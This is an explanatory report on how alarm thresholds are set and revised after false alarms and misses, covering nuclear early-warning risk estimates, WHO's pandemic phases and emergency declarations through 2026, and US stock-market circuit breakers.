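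The change could happen without anyone announcing a new policy. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one false alarm from either satellites or radars could be enough. Because NORAD also worried about sabotage, in a crisis it would have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

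Tension should lower the amount of further evidence required, because an attack is more likely in a crisis. But it is a poor substitute for a second sensor, because it lasts for weeks and would seem to confirm every false alarm in that time. In a 30-day crisis, the two imaginary sensors from earlier would give about 16 separate false indications, but only 0.016 overlapping ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real attack during the crisis, and that both sensors would be certain to detect it.

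| Evidence required | False alarms expected in 30 days | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 16 | 0.6% |
| Two sensors | 0.016 | 86% |

Even with a risk of attack this high, a report from one sensor would almost certainly be false. Officers would dismiss most such reports within minutes, but each would be a chance to make a mistake when it could do the most harm.

Russia's published doctrine has moved towards acting on warning. The 2020 version allowed for nuclear use if Russia received reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. In November 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means", without specifying that the attack must be nuclear. Podvig, writing in February 2025, thought the wording might be meant to keep opponents uncertain. The reasons for waiting have not changed, and he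 expected the basic procedures to be the same. But he thought US-Russian hostility was at its most intense since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and warned that false alarms would become more dangerous if Russia actually adopted launch on warning.

### Estimates of war by mistake

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) combined NORAD's figures with a model of the launch sequence. They concluded that if both sides adopted launch on warning, about half of all lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They thought the superpowers expected to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis.

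In models of this kind, the danger comes from alarms that last longer than the time available for a decision. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of y minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

Barrett and colleagues give 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. For American leaders under launch on warning, their central estimates of w are about 20 minutes for missiles from silos and just over 3 minutes for missiles from submarines. The table uses these values for a 30-day crisis with about 21 display conferences, based on the 1983 rate of 255 a year.

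| If every alarm appeared to show | Chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time | Unresolved alarms expected in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles from silos | 0.3% | 0.06 |
| Missiles from submarines | 40% | 8 |

The answer varies more than 100-fold depending on which missiles the alarm appears to show. An estimate of one crisis in two lies between these extremes, but small changes in the assumptions would change it a lot.

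Marsh had already criticised an earlier study by Sennott and Crissey on two grounds. The study counted display conferences as false alarms, though NORAD used that term only for displays that wrongly showed missiles heading for defended territory. It also assumed that retaliation follows automatically if an alarm lasts too long, though people made the decision at every stage. The second objection is stronger, because a president with three minutes and one doubtful signal might well do nothing. But Marsh's own figure of 19,467 years tends to understate the risk. It excludes human error and sabotage, and assumes independent sensor faults and highly reliable computers, although a computer test and a faulty chip caused the worst alarms of 1979 and 1980.

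Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the annual probability that either country would launch in response to a false alarm. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a launch. A false alarm has to reach the highest level, and leaders then have to decide to launch. The model runs 10,000 times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range. Its false-alarm rates come from NORAD's figures for 1977–1983. Its most likely rate of crises is one in 50 years, with each lasting 13 to 30 days.

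| Assumption | Mean annual probability | Median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The model's most important input, the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, is also its least certain. No leader has ever done so, so there are no data on how often one would. For a crisis, the model treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods, it counts the Norwegian rocket as one case in which a leader considered launching and did not, which lowers the average to 33%. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never faced that decision, the case would not count and the average would return to 50%. The formula thus counts a dangerous episode that ended well as evidence that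 a launch is less likely.

The model also assumes that Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Russian leaders would wait for explosions before launching, most of the risk on the Russian side disappears. Barrett and colleagues also calculate that 37 years without such a war is strong evidence only against annual probabilities above 8%. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without one would still be 47%, and at 0.02% it would be 99%.

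The comparisons between policies are somewhat more useful than the totals. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping both forces off alert half the time would lower it to 0.5%. Moving the submarines would not change the number of false alarms but would give people longer to recognise them. This result depends less on how often leaders would launch, though it still assumes they would consider launching before any explosion.

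### Whether false alarms dulled operators or trained them

Alarms that come every day and are easy to check are the most likely to produce a cry-wolf effect. Some people close to the American system feared this effect. After the alarm of November 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

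The bomber force's behaviour doesn't show a cry-wolf effect. On 6 June 1980, three days after a false alarm that everyone knew about, SAC's crews went to their aircraft and started the engines again. The rule left the duty officer little discretion, and a needless response did little harm, so past false alarms could do little to weaken the response. Fighters had taken off the previous November but did not in June, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that NORAD had learned something.

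Experience also seems to have helped officers recognise errors. In June 1980 they noticed that the numbers made no sense as an attack. Soviet operators knew that their equipment was unreliable and took this into account when interpreting strange signals, as Petrov did. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the order.

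That episode could equally be a warning, because officers with the same habit of doubt might also have ignored a genuine order. They may have been skilled at telling false orders from real ones, or they may have come to doubt every order, which would be a cry-wolf effect. A record of only false alarms can't show which, because both lead to the same correct decision. Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem when they asked whether the controllers, who had seemed confused even after they knew the data were wrong, could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

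Exercises could provide the missing evidence if some included a realistic simulated attack and the officers did not know which. But realistic test data can cause false alarms, as happened at NORAD in 1979. The Soviet Union had a similar accident in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The resulting alarm of a missile attack from China reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

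## Adding severity and intermediate alert levels: pandemic declarations since 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that coordinates responses to outbreaks, also used a staged alarm in 2009. Its stages measured how far a new influenza virus had spread but not how much harm it did. A virus that was mild for most people reached the top stage within weeks, and some governments bought far more vaccine than they used. WHO then changed its scale. In later outbreaks, critics instead accused it of raising the alarm too late.

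### A scale that measured spread

WHO's 2009 guidance divided the approach of an influenza pandemic into six phases.

| Phase | What had to be observed | Date reached in 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Flu viruses in animals, none known to infect people | |
| 2 | An animal virus known to have infected people | |
| 3 | Scattered human cases or small clusters | |
| 4 | Spread between people that sustains outbreaks in a community | 27 April |
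| 5 | Such outbreaks in two countries in one WHO region | 29 April |
| 6 | Such outbreaks in a second WHO region as well | 11 June |

None of the phase definitions mentions deaths or serious illness. A committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, later reviewed the response. Its report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), explains that planners had spent a decade preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which kills about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passes from person to person. For a virus like that, a scale based on spread makes sense, because any version that reached Phase 6 would probably be a disaster. The H1N1 swine flu virus that appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009 spread easily, but the vast majority of people who caught it did not need hospital treatment.

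WHO hesitated before moving to Phase 6, the last on its scale. At a meeting of member states in May, Britain, Japan and others asked it not to raise the phase on the basis of spread alone. Margaret Chan, the Director-General, declared Phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported almost 30,000 confirmed cases and 144 deaths. She called the pandemic moderate, but the phases did not measure severity.

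WHO had a second alarm, which Chan had already used on 25 April. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, allow the Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and issue recommendations on matters such as travel and treatment. As with a tornado warning, the decision leaves room for judgment. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who decides.

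### What Phase 6 set off

About three-quarters of countries had a pandemic plan by 2009, and many plans tied national measures to WHO's phases. Some governments had also signed advance contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at Phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses for about €870 million, enough to give two doses to roughly three-quarters of its population. One dose turned out to be enough for most people, and fewer than one in ten people in France got vaccinated. In January 2010 France cancelled 50 million of the doses.

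The contracts tied a large expense to a signal that contained no information about severity. Waiting for severity data would not have worked either, because vaccine takes about six months to produce. Fineberg's committee found that severity was still very uncertain well after countries had to place their orders.

Severity was hard to judge from early death counts. On 11 June, about 0.5% of confirmed cases had died. At that rate, the virus would have killed nearly 7 million people if it had infected a fifth of the world's 6.8 billion. That estimate was more than 20 times too high, mainly because people with mild illness seldom got tested. Hospital figures were also alarming. Of 899 patients admitted in Mexico by 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died.

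Suppose that in a severe pandemic the French vaccine order would have saved 10,000 lives, each worth €2 million. By the cost rule from earlier, spending €870 million was then worthwhile if the chance of a severe pandemic was above about 4%, a threshold that was easy to meet in June 2009. If France had been certain it could cancel half the order for free once the virus proved mild, the threshold would have been about 2%. Governments could therefore have reduced the cost of a false alarm by negotiating better cancellation terms, without delaying their orders. Britain's contract with GlaxoSmithKline, one of its suppliers, had no break clause.

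### The backlash

In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, proposed a motion about "faked pandemics". Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, led the Assembly's inquiry. In June 2010 he reported that the response had wasted large sums of public money and frightened people without justification. He also criticised WHO for refusing to name the members of its Emergency Committee.

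The same month, the medical journal BMJ published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter. They found that scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on stockpiling flu drugs had taken fees from companies that made those drugs, and that WHO had not disclosed this. Critics suspected that similar ties had led WHO to declare Phase 6, a decision worth a great deal of money to vaccine makers.

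Critics also accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to make the declaration possible. One of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO removed those words in May 2009 without announcing or explaining the change. Fineberg's committee concluded that the official definition had always depended only on spread, and that WHO was trying to make its documents consistent. In WHO's *Bulletin* in 2011, the researcher Peter Doshi argued that WHO had never formally defined a pandemic, only the pandemic phases.

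On either account, the edit did not lower the threshold. Phase 6 had no severity test in the previous (2005) version of the scale, so the virus would have reached it with or without the deleted words. But members of the public who had read the old description could reasonably have taken a declared pandemic to mean mass death. WHO had let people believe that its alarm meant something worse than it did, and this can make a correct alarm look false.

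WHO rejected the accusations. Keiji Fukuda, its senior influenza official, said it was "wrong and irresponsible" to call the pandemic a fake. Chan wrote to the BMJ that commercial interests had not entered her decision-making "for one second".

### What the Fineberg committee found

The committee had full access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed several of the critics, including Flynn and the editor of the BMJ. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. It also pointed out that WHO delayed Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to trigger the contracts. The committee wasn't entirely independent, because WHO's Director-General appoints such committees and many of its members were government health officials. But the timing of the declaration is on public record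 and supports the committee's conclusion.

It was more critical of WHO's procedures. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anybody, but published the details only when the pandemic ended in August 2010. WHO had kept the members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy made people suspicious. It had also consulted only some of the members before moving from Phase 4 to Phase 5.

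The committee's main criticism of the scale was that it was "needlessly complex", with more stages than different responses. A move from one phase to the next made headlines even when it required no new action. The committee suggested three phases instead, called baseline, alert and pandemic.

It also criticised the lack of a consistent, understandable measure of severity, but did not want to add severity to the definition of a pandemic. Spread can be established fairly quickly, whereas severity varies from place to place and is hardest to estimate at the start, when the declaration would be most useful. It recommended that WHO measure severity separately, using several indicators such as deaths, hospital admissions and pressure on health services, and practise doing so in every ordinary flu season. CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, an article from a University of Minnesota research centre five years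 after the pandemic, quotes Fineberg as writing that decisions about the response "logically depend on both spread and severity".

Even so, the committee did not advise WHO to be slower to raise the alarm. It warned that a severe pandemic could kill tens of millions, and press coverage of its draft included the same warning (Cheng, 2011, *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*). The committee attributed WHO's decisions to public health officials' belief that it is better to err on the side of safety when serious harm is possible. This means preferring false alarms to misses, but neither WHO nor the committee stated how many false alarms would be acceptable.

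### Whether 2009 was a false alarm

By August 2010 countries had reported about 18,500 deaths in the H1N1 pandemic, counting only people whose infection a laboratory had confirmed. It is misleading to compare that count with the toll of ordinary seasonal flu, which made the pandemic look trivial, because WHO's current estimate of 290,000 to 650,000 seasonal flu deaths a year comes from statistical models.

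Two groups later modelled the pandemic's deaths.

| Method | Estimated deaths | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory-confirmed deaths | About 18,500 | To August 2010 |
| Dawood and colleagues, 2012 | 284,500 (range 151,700 to 575,400) | First 12 months in each country |
| Simonsen and colleagues, 2013 | 123,000 to 203,000, respiratory deaths only | April to December 2009 |

Dawood and colleagues multiplied estimates of how many people fell ill by estimates of the share of the sick who died, and adjusted the death rates upwards for poorer countries. Their range is so wide because they had direct data on illness from only 12 countries and on death rates from only five, all rich. Simonsen and colleagues instead looked for unusual rises in recorded deaths in about 20 countries and extrapolated to the rest. Both results are many times the number of confirmed deaths, about 15 times in the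 case of Dawood's central estimate.

The pandemic therefore killed about as many people as a normal flu season, or somewhat fewer, but the victims were much younger. Dawood and colleagues estimated that 80% were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills older people. In the United States, according to figures in the Fineberg report, the risk of death was seven times higher for children than in a typical flu season and 12 times higher for working-age adults.

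Whether this was a false alarm depends on how the event is defined, as with the brief, weak tornado that counts as a full hit. Phase 6 was meant to signal the worldwide spread of a new flu virus, which happened. But governments also used it as a trigger for buying vaccine for most of their populations, which only a severe pandemic would have justified. For that purpose it was a false alarm, because the pandemic was not that severe. In August 2009 US government advisers had described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, with a midpoint about five times the later estimate.

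### Separating the global alarm from national action

In interim guidance in 2013, WHO cut its six pandemic phases to four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition), which describe the average situation around the world. More importantly, each government was to assess the risk in its own country and choose its response accordingly, so a change in the global phase would no longer set off national plans automatically.

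WHO published its method for measuring severity, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, in 2017, six years after the committee asked for one. It has three parts: how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much strain it puts on health services. Countries rate each part against their own past flu seasons, on a scale that runs up to "extraordinary". One common way to set the levels rates a peak as high if it exceeds about 90% of the peaks that past seasons would predict, and as extraordinary if it exceeds about 97.5%. This fixes the false-alarm rate, as in earlier sections, because roughly one ordinary peak in 40 would be rated extraordinary by chance.

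The 2009 virus spread widely and was dangerous for a small group of young people, but put moderate strain on most hospitals. Averaging the three parts into a single severity score would have hidden these differences. Separate ratings can support different actions, such as early treatment for those at risk without school closures for everybody.

The new system made an expensive false alarm less likely, but it also weakened the global alarm, because a government can ignore it if no national plan depends on it.

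### Ebola in 2014

Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014. Liberia confirmed cases a week later and Sierra Leone in May. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. In late July an infected traveller flew to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city. WHO convened an Emergency Committee on 6 August, and Chan declared an international emergency on 8 August, after 1,711 reported cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

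Commentators have often suggested that the criticism after 2009 made WHO slow to act. This would be a form of the cry-wolf effect in which false alarms discourage the people who raise the alarm, rather than those who hear it. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial.

Chan declared an international emergency over polio on 5 May 2014, during the supposed paralysis, when countries had reported only 68 cases of wild polio so far that year. She would probably not have done this if she had lost her nerve, although the declaration carried less risk of another embarrassment because it supported an eradication campaign that most governments already backed.

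Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show other reasons. By early June, WHO officials were discussing an emergency declaration, but they worried that even a justified one would anger the affected countries, damage their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. One official called a declaration a last resort.

The concern was realistic. In 2015, an independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. Fineberg's committee had already said that the regulations' most important structural weakness was the lack of enforceable penalties for such measures. A declaration can therefore harm the country that reported the outbreak, which gives other countries a reason to report late.

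Officials also had some reason to think, wrongly, that this Ebola outbreak was ending. No earlier one had exceeded about 425 cases, all had ended without an international emergency, and cases in Guinea seemed to fall in late April. WHO had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half. The Stocking panel blamed poor information and WHO's reluctance to challenge governments, among other things. These causes are better documented than fear of repeating 2009 and could explain the delay on their own, though that fear may have added to it.

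### Ebola in 2019 and COVID-19 in 2020

The next large Ebola outbreak, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, supports the same conclusion. The Emergency Committee met three times between October 2018 and June 2019 and advised against a declaration each time. After the June meeting its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. He had served on Fineberg's committee and knew the history of 2009 well, but the losses he had in mind were restrictions on travel and trade. The late declaration did not mean a late response, since health workers had already vaccinated more than 150,000 people when WHO declared an emergency in July 2019.

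With COVID-19, the warning signs came much faster. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January 2020, and a week later Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. When the Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, there were about 580 confirmed cases, only ten of them outside China. The committee was almost evenly split on whether the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General since 2017, did not declare one. The committee met again on 30 January, when there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, and Tedros then declared an emergency.

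According to the published statement from the committee's January meeting, several members thought a declaration premature because of its "restrictive and binary nature". The chair, Didier Houssin, had been France's director-general for health in 2009, when France ordered the 94 million doses, but nobody has shown that this made him cautious.

The table compares how long WHO took after a second country had confirmed a case.

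| Emergency declared | Days since a second country confirmed a case | Reported cases at declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swine flu, April 2009 | 2 | Fewer than 30 confirmed, hundreds suspected |
| Ebola, August 2014 | 131 | 1,711, including suspected cases |
| Ebola, July 2019 | 36 | About 2,500 |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | 17 | About 7,800 |

The three later declarations were all slower than the first, as we would expect if fear of another 2009 had made WHO more cautious. But four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. WHO had prepared for flu pandemics, and a flu virus that is spreading in two countries will probably spread everywhere, while Ebola usually does not. Even without the experience of 2009, a committee would have had good reason to wait longer for Ebola.

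Governments' slow response to the COVID-19 emergency declaration probably mattered more than the delay in making it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19 in 2021, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week sooner. It also called February 2020 a lost month, in which most governments waited to see what would happen. Many took strong action only around 11 March, when Tedros first described the outbreak as a pandemic. By then the word had no formal status, because WHO no longer used its six phases. Its effect is hard to separate from that of events in Italy, where hospitals were being overwhelmed the same week. Still, many governments took six weeks to act strongly after the declaration, which suggests that compliance was a bigger problem for WHO than its threshold.

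### Proposals for an intermediate alert

Under the regulations in force in 2020, an outbreak either was an international emergency or was not. With only one alert level, the same threshold has to suit every response that depends on it. A low threshold brings money and experts early but may also bring travel bans over a small outbreak. Raising it avoids needless bans but delays the help.

The Stocking panel proposed an intermediate level in 2015 to engage other countries earlier. A review chaired by Houssin the following year named it the International Public Health Alert. In January 2020, his Emergency Committee again asked WHO to consider such a level. When governments began to renegotiate the regulations in 2022, the United States proposed both an intermediate alert and a separate one for regional emergencies. Member states rejected a provision in a later draft for an "early action alert,"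 which would have covered events that fell short of an international emergency but still needed WHO's recommendations.

There is a reasonable case against an intermediate level. Governments that ignored the full alarm in February 2020 might well have ignored a weaker one, and others might have responded to it with travel bans. Fineberg's objection to the old phases also applies, because an extra level is useful only if it leads to a different action.

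WHO can get some of the benefits of an intermediate alert without creating one. It already grades emergencies internally from 1 to 3 to decide how many staff and how much money to commit. Since 2015 it has also had a contingency fund that it can spend before any international declaration. Fineberg's committee had proposed a similar fund, but only for use during a declared emergency. The 2015 fund is better suited to weak evidence, because sending a few experts to investigate a suspicious outbreak costs little if it turns out to be a false alarm. But these measures don't let WHO put pressure on other governments, which was the main purpose of an intermediate alert.

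### The pandemic emergency

Member states added an alert level above the international emergency instead of one below it. Think Global Health connects the change with the slow response to COVID-19, when the regulations did not define a pandemic. According to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, the new level is meant to trigger more effective international collaboration when an event is at risk of becoming, or has become, a pandemic.

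The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) defines a "pandemic emergency" as an international emergency that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within multiple countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
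3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The second and third conditions introduce severity, which was not part of the Phase 6 definition. Fineberg's committee had wanted to keep severity out of the definition because it is hard to estimate early. The words "at high risk" partly address that concern because they allow a declaration before hospitals fill up, but they also leave a great deal to judgment. In June 2009, people could have argued from Mexico's intensive-care figures that swine flu met all four conditions, or from the mild cases elsewhere that it met only the first.

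Requiring all four conditions makes the trigger less sensitive, just as requiring two sensors to agree does. If the evidence for a real pandemic were 90% likely to satisfy each condition in time, and the conditions were independent, it would satisfy all four only about 66% of the time. In practice the conditions are closely related, because a disease that overwhelms hospitals in many countries will also disrupt their economies, so the figure would lie between 66% and 90%. The definition contains no numbers, and the Assembly asked WHO to develop a risk-assessment approach to guide these decisions.

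The amended regulations came into force on 19 September 2025, but not in the eleven countries that had rejected them, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada. Seven of the eleven rejected the changes because their parliaments had to approve them first, and they were expected to accept them later. It is unclear what a WHO declaration of a pandemic emergency would mean for a country that had not accepted the category.

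It is also unclear how much the new level adds. The amended regulations require WHO to help countries obtain vaccines and medicines fairly, but this duty applies in any international emergency. Under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, manufacturers that join a sharing scheme would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. That would clearly separate the two levels, but it would also give manufacturers and governments a financial interest in where the threshold lies, as the vaccine contracts did in 2009.

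### Declarations from 2022 to 2026

In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, although nine members of his committee were against it and six in favour. He declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024, after a new variant spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to its neighbours. The country had by then reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year. Africa's public health agency, the Africa CDC, had declared a continental emergency the day before, a measure close to the regional alert that the United States had proposed. The second mpox emergency ended in September 2025.

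On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital, Kampala. Uganda had reported its first case two days before the declaration. WHO thought the outbreak was probably much larger than reported, partly because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive.

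According to WHO (2026), the emergency declaration was the first a Director-General had made before convening an Emergency Committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with the declaration, and also agreed that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low globally.

This declaration was about as fast as one can be, but it still came late. Anderson (2026), writing for the news site Health Policy Watch, quotes a WHO officer who thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. Fighting had displaced health workers, and the early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid. Routine tests, designed for the more common Zaire type of Ebola, failed to detect this one. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could identify it, in Kinshasa. If the number of cases doubled every two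 weeks, eight weeks without detection would have made the outbreak 16 times larger.

A more sensitive trigger would not have helped during those weeks, because the signal never reached the people who could have acted on it. In the bell-curve model, the problem was poor evidence rather than a badly placed threshold. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, complained that WHO was a little late to identify the outbreak. Tedros replied that WHO supports national surveillance and does not replace it, and he declined to blame cuts in US funding. Better tests near the outbreak would probably have gained more time than any change to the rules for declaring an emergency.

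By mid-August the country had more than 5,000 confirmed cases, and Tedros said the epidemic "had a big head start", as Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reports. The epidemic was spreading faster than any previous Ebola outbreak. The Emergency Committee met again that month and advised that the epidemic was still an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

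WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the country by 17 November, a death rate of about 49%. Kenya and Nigeria had reported no new cases since early November and were counting down to the end of their outbreaks. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that a week later the totals had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, and the international emergency remained in force.

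WHO had not declared a pandemic emergency over any disease by then. The Ebola epidemic was far deadlier for those infected than swine flu, but it did not meet the first condition because sustained spread was largely confined to one country. It would also have stayed below the top phase of the 2009 scale, which was based only on spread. The new definition seems to work as intended here, provided that governments don't do less because the highest alarm hasn't been raised. An epidemic that has killed almost 6,000 people needs a large response at any alert level.

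## Revising a threshold after a false alarm or a miss: stock-market circuit breakers

WHO rewrote its pandemic scale after a single pandemic, and the US Weather Service appears to have raised its threshold for tornado warnings after a single deadly spring. US stock exchanges have revised their trigger for halting the whole market more often. Since 1988 they have changed it after a false alarm, after a miss, and once because the threshold had drifted. Regulators published their reasons, so we can check how much evidence supported each change.

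### What a market-wide halt is for

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount from its previous close. US exchanges introduced theirs after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. The next day, trading stopped in many individual shares because sellers far outnumbered buyers. Several exchanges for options and futures (contracts whose value depends on share prices) suspended trading at different times. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, which guarantee that trades go through, had failed. A presidential task force recommended planning such halts in advance and coordinating them across markets.

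*Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US exchanges, says a halt is justified when prices fall so abruptly that liquidity might run out and exchanges might close in an uncoordinated way. Liquidity is the ease with which people can sell without driving the price down. Regulators did not intend halts to stop prices from reaching a new level, so a halt has not failed just because prices keep falling afterwards.

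A halt is therefore a false alarm if liquidity was not running out, and a collapse of liquidity without a halt is a miss. Because a halt may prevent the collapse it guards against, the absence of a collapse does not show that the alarm was false. But investigators can check liquidity at the time by looking at how many shares buyers were offering to take, how far apart the buying and selling prices were, and whether brokers were having trouble filling orders.

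### A threshold that drifted

The first rules halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Since the size of a fall in percentage terms is

percentage fall = points lost / previous close

a threshold in points becomes more sensitive whenever the index rises. In October 1988, with the Dow at about 2,100, the two thresholds were falls of 12% and 19%. By July 1996 they were falls of 4.5% and 7%. In January 1997, with the Dow near 6,500, a loss of 250 points was less than 4%. Nobody had decided to make the trigger three times as sensitive.

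The regulators who proposed the thresholds had expected to review them every quarter and keep them at about 12% and 20% of the Dow. Regulators extended the temporary rules every year, but the number of points stayed the same for more than eight years. In 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, though restoring the first to 12% would have taken about 780. By October the Dow had risen again, and 350 points was only about 4.5%.

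| Year of change | Thresholds | Percentage fall at the time | Length of first halt | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 250 and 400 Dow points | 12% and 19% | 1 hour | Crash of 1987 |
| 1996 | Unchanged | 4.5% and 7% | 30 minutes | Faster trading systems |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 Dow points | 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes | Drift |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | Same | 1 hour, or 30 minutes after 2 p.m. | False alarm of October 1997 |
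| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | Same | 15 minutes | Miss of May 2010 |
| 2022 | Unchanged, made permanent | Same | 15 minutes | Halts of March 2020 |

Most of these dates and figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and several large trading and investment firms. It describes a pendulum swinging between wide and narrow thresholds. According to the report, people judged the original 12% and 19% too high. SEC staff explain the 1997 change differently. The thresholds had been left to drift far below 12% and 19%, and regulators had been urging the exchanges to raise them.

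### The false alarm of 27 October 1997

The circuit breaker fired for the first time on 27 October 1997, when turmoil in Asian markets set off heavy selling in New York. The Dow had lost 350 points, or 4.54%, by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. It resumed at 3:06, and at 3:30 the loss reached 550 points. This triggered a second halt, of one hour, which was longer than the time left in the session, so the market closed for the day. The Dow finished down 7.2% and rose 4.7% the next day.

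SEC staff interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokers and the three most active mutual fund groups. All the firms said the first threshold was too low. None reported panic selling by customers, and few had trouble filling orders. The staff also found in trading records that buyers were still absorbing sales in the final minutes, although the gap between buying and selling prices had widened. A fall of 4.54% was not especially rare, since the Dow had fallen at least that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

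This is good evidence of a false alarm because it concerns liquidity at the time rather than the recovery the next day. The first halt did little harm. According to the staff, most firms waited for it to end. The early close was more serious. One firm lost over $1 million because it could not close out an options position, and traders said many firms could have had severe losses if the market had closed early on a day when large numbers of options expired.

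In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. They also decided that a 10% fall would no longer halt trading after 2:30 p.m., so that the market could close normally. The evidence from October 1997 showed that 4.5% was too low for a half-hour halt and 7% was too low for closing the market. The market had not fallen far enough to show whether the first threshold should be 8%, 10% or 12%. The new 10% and 20% thresholds were, however, close to the original first two.

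### The miss of 6 May 2010

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and then rebounded within minutes. In this "flash crash", buyers for some shares disappeared and those shares traded for a penny, although 86% of shares stayed within 10% of their price at 2:40. The circuit breaker did not fire, even though liquidity had run out in part of the market.

The threshold was only one reason the circuit breakers did not halt trading in 2010. Another was a rule that a 10% fall would not halt trading after 2:30 p.m., which the exchanges had added in response to the false alarm of 1997. The Dow did not start its plunge until after that time, so trading would have continued even if the index had fallen 10%. Lowering the threshold alone would not have been enough to halt a similar crash at the same time of day.

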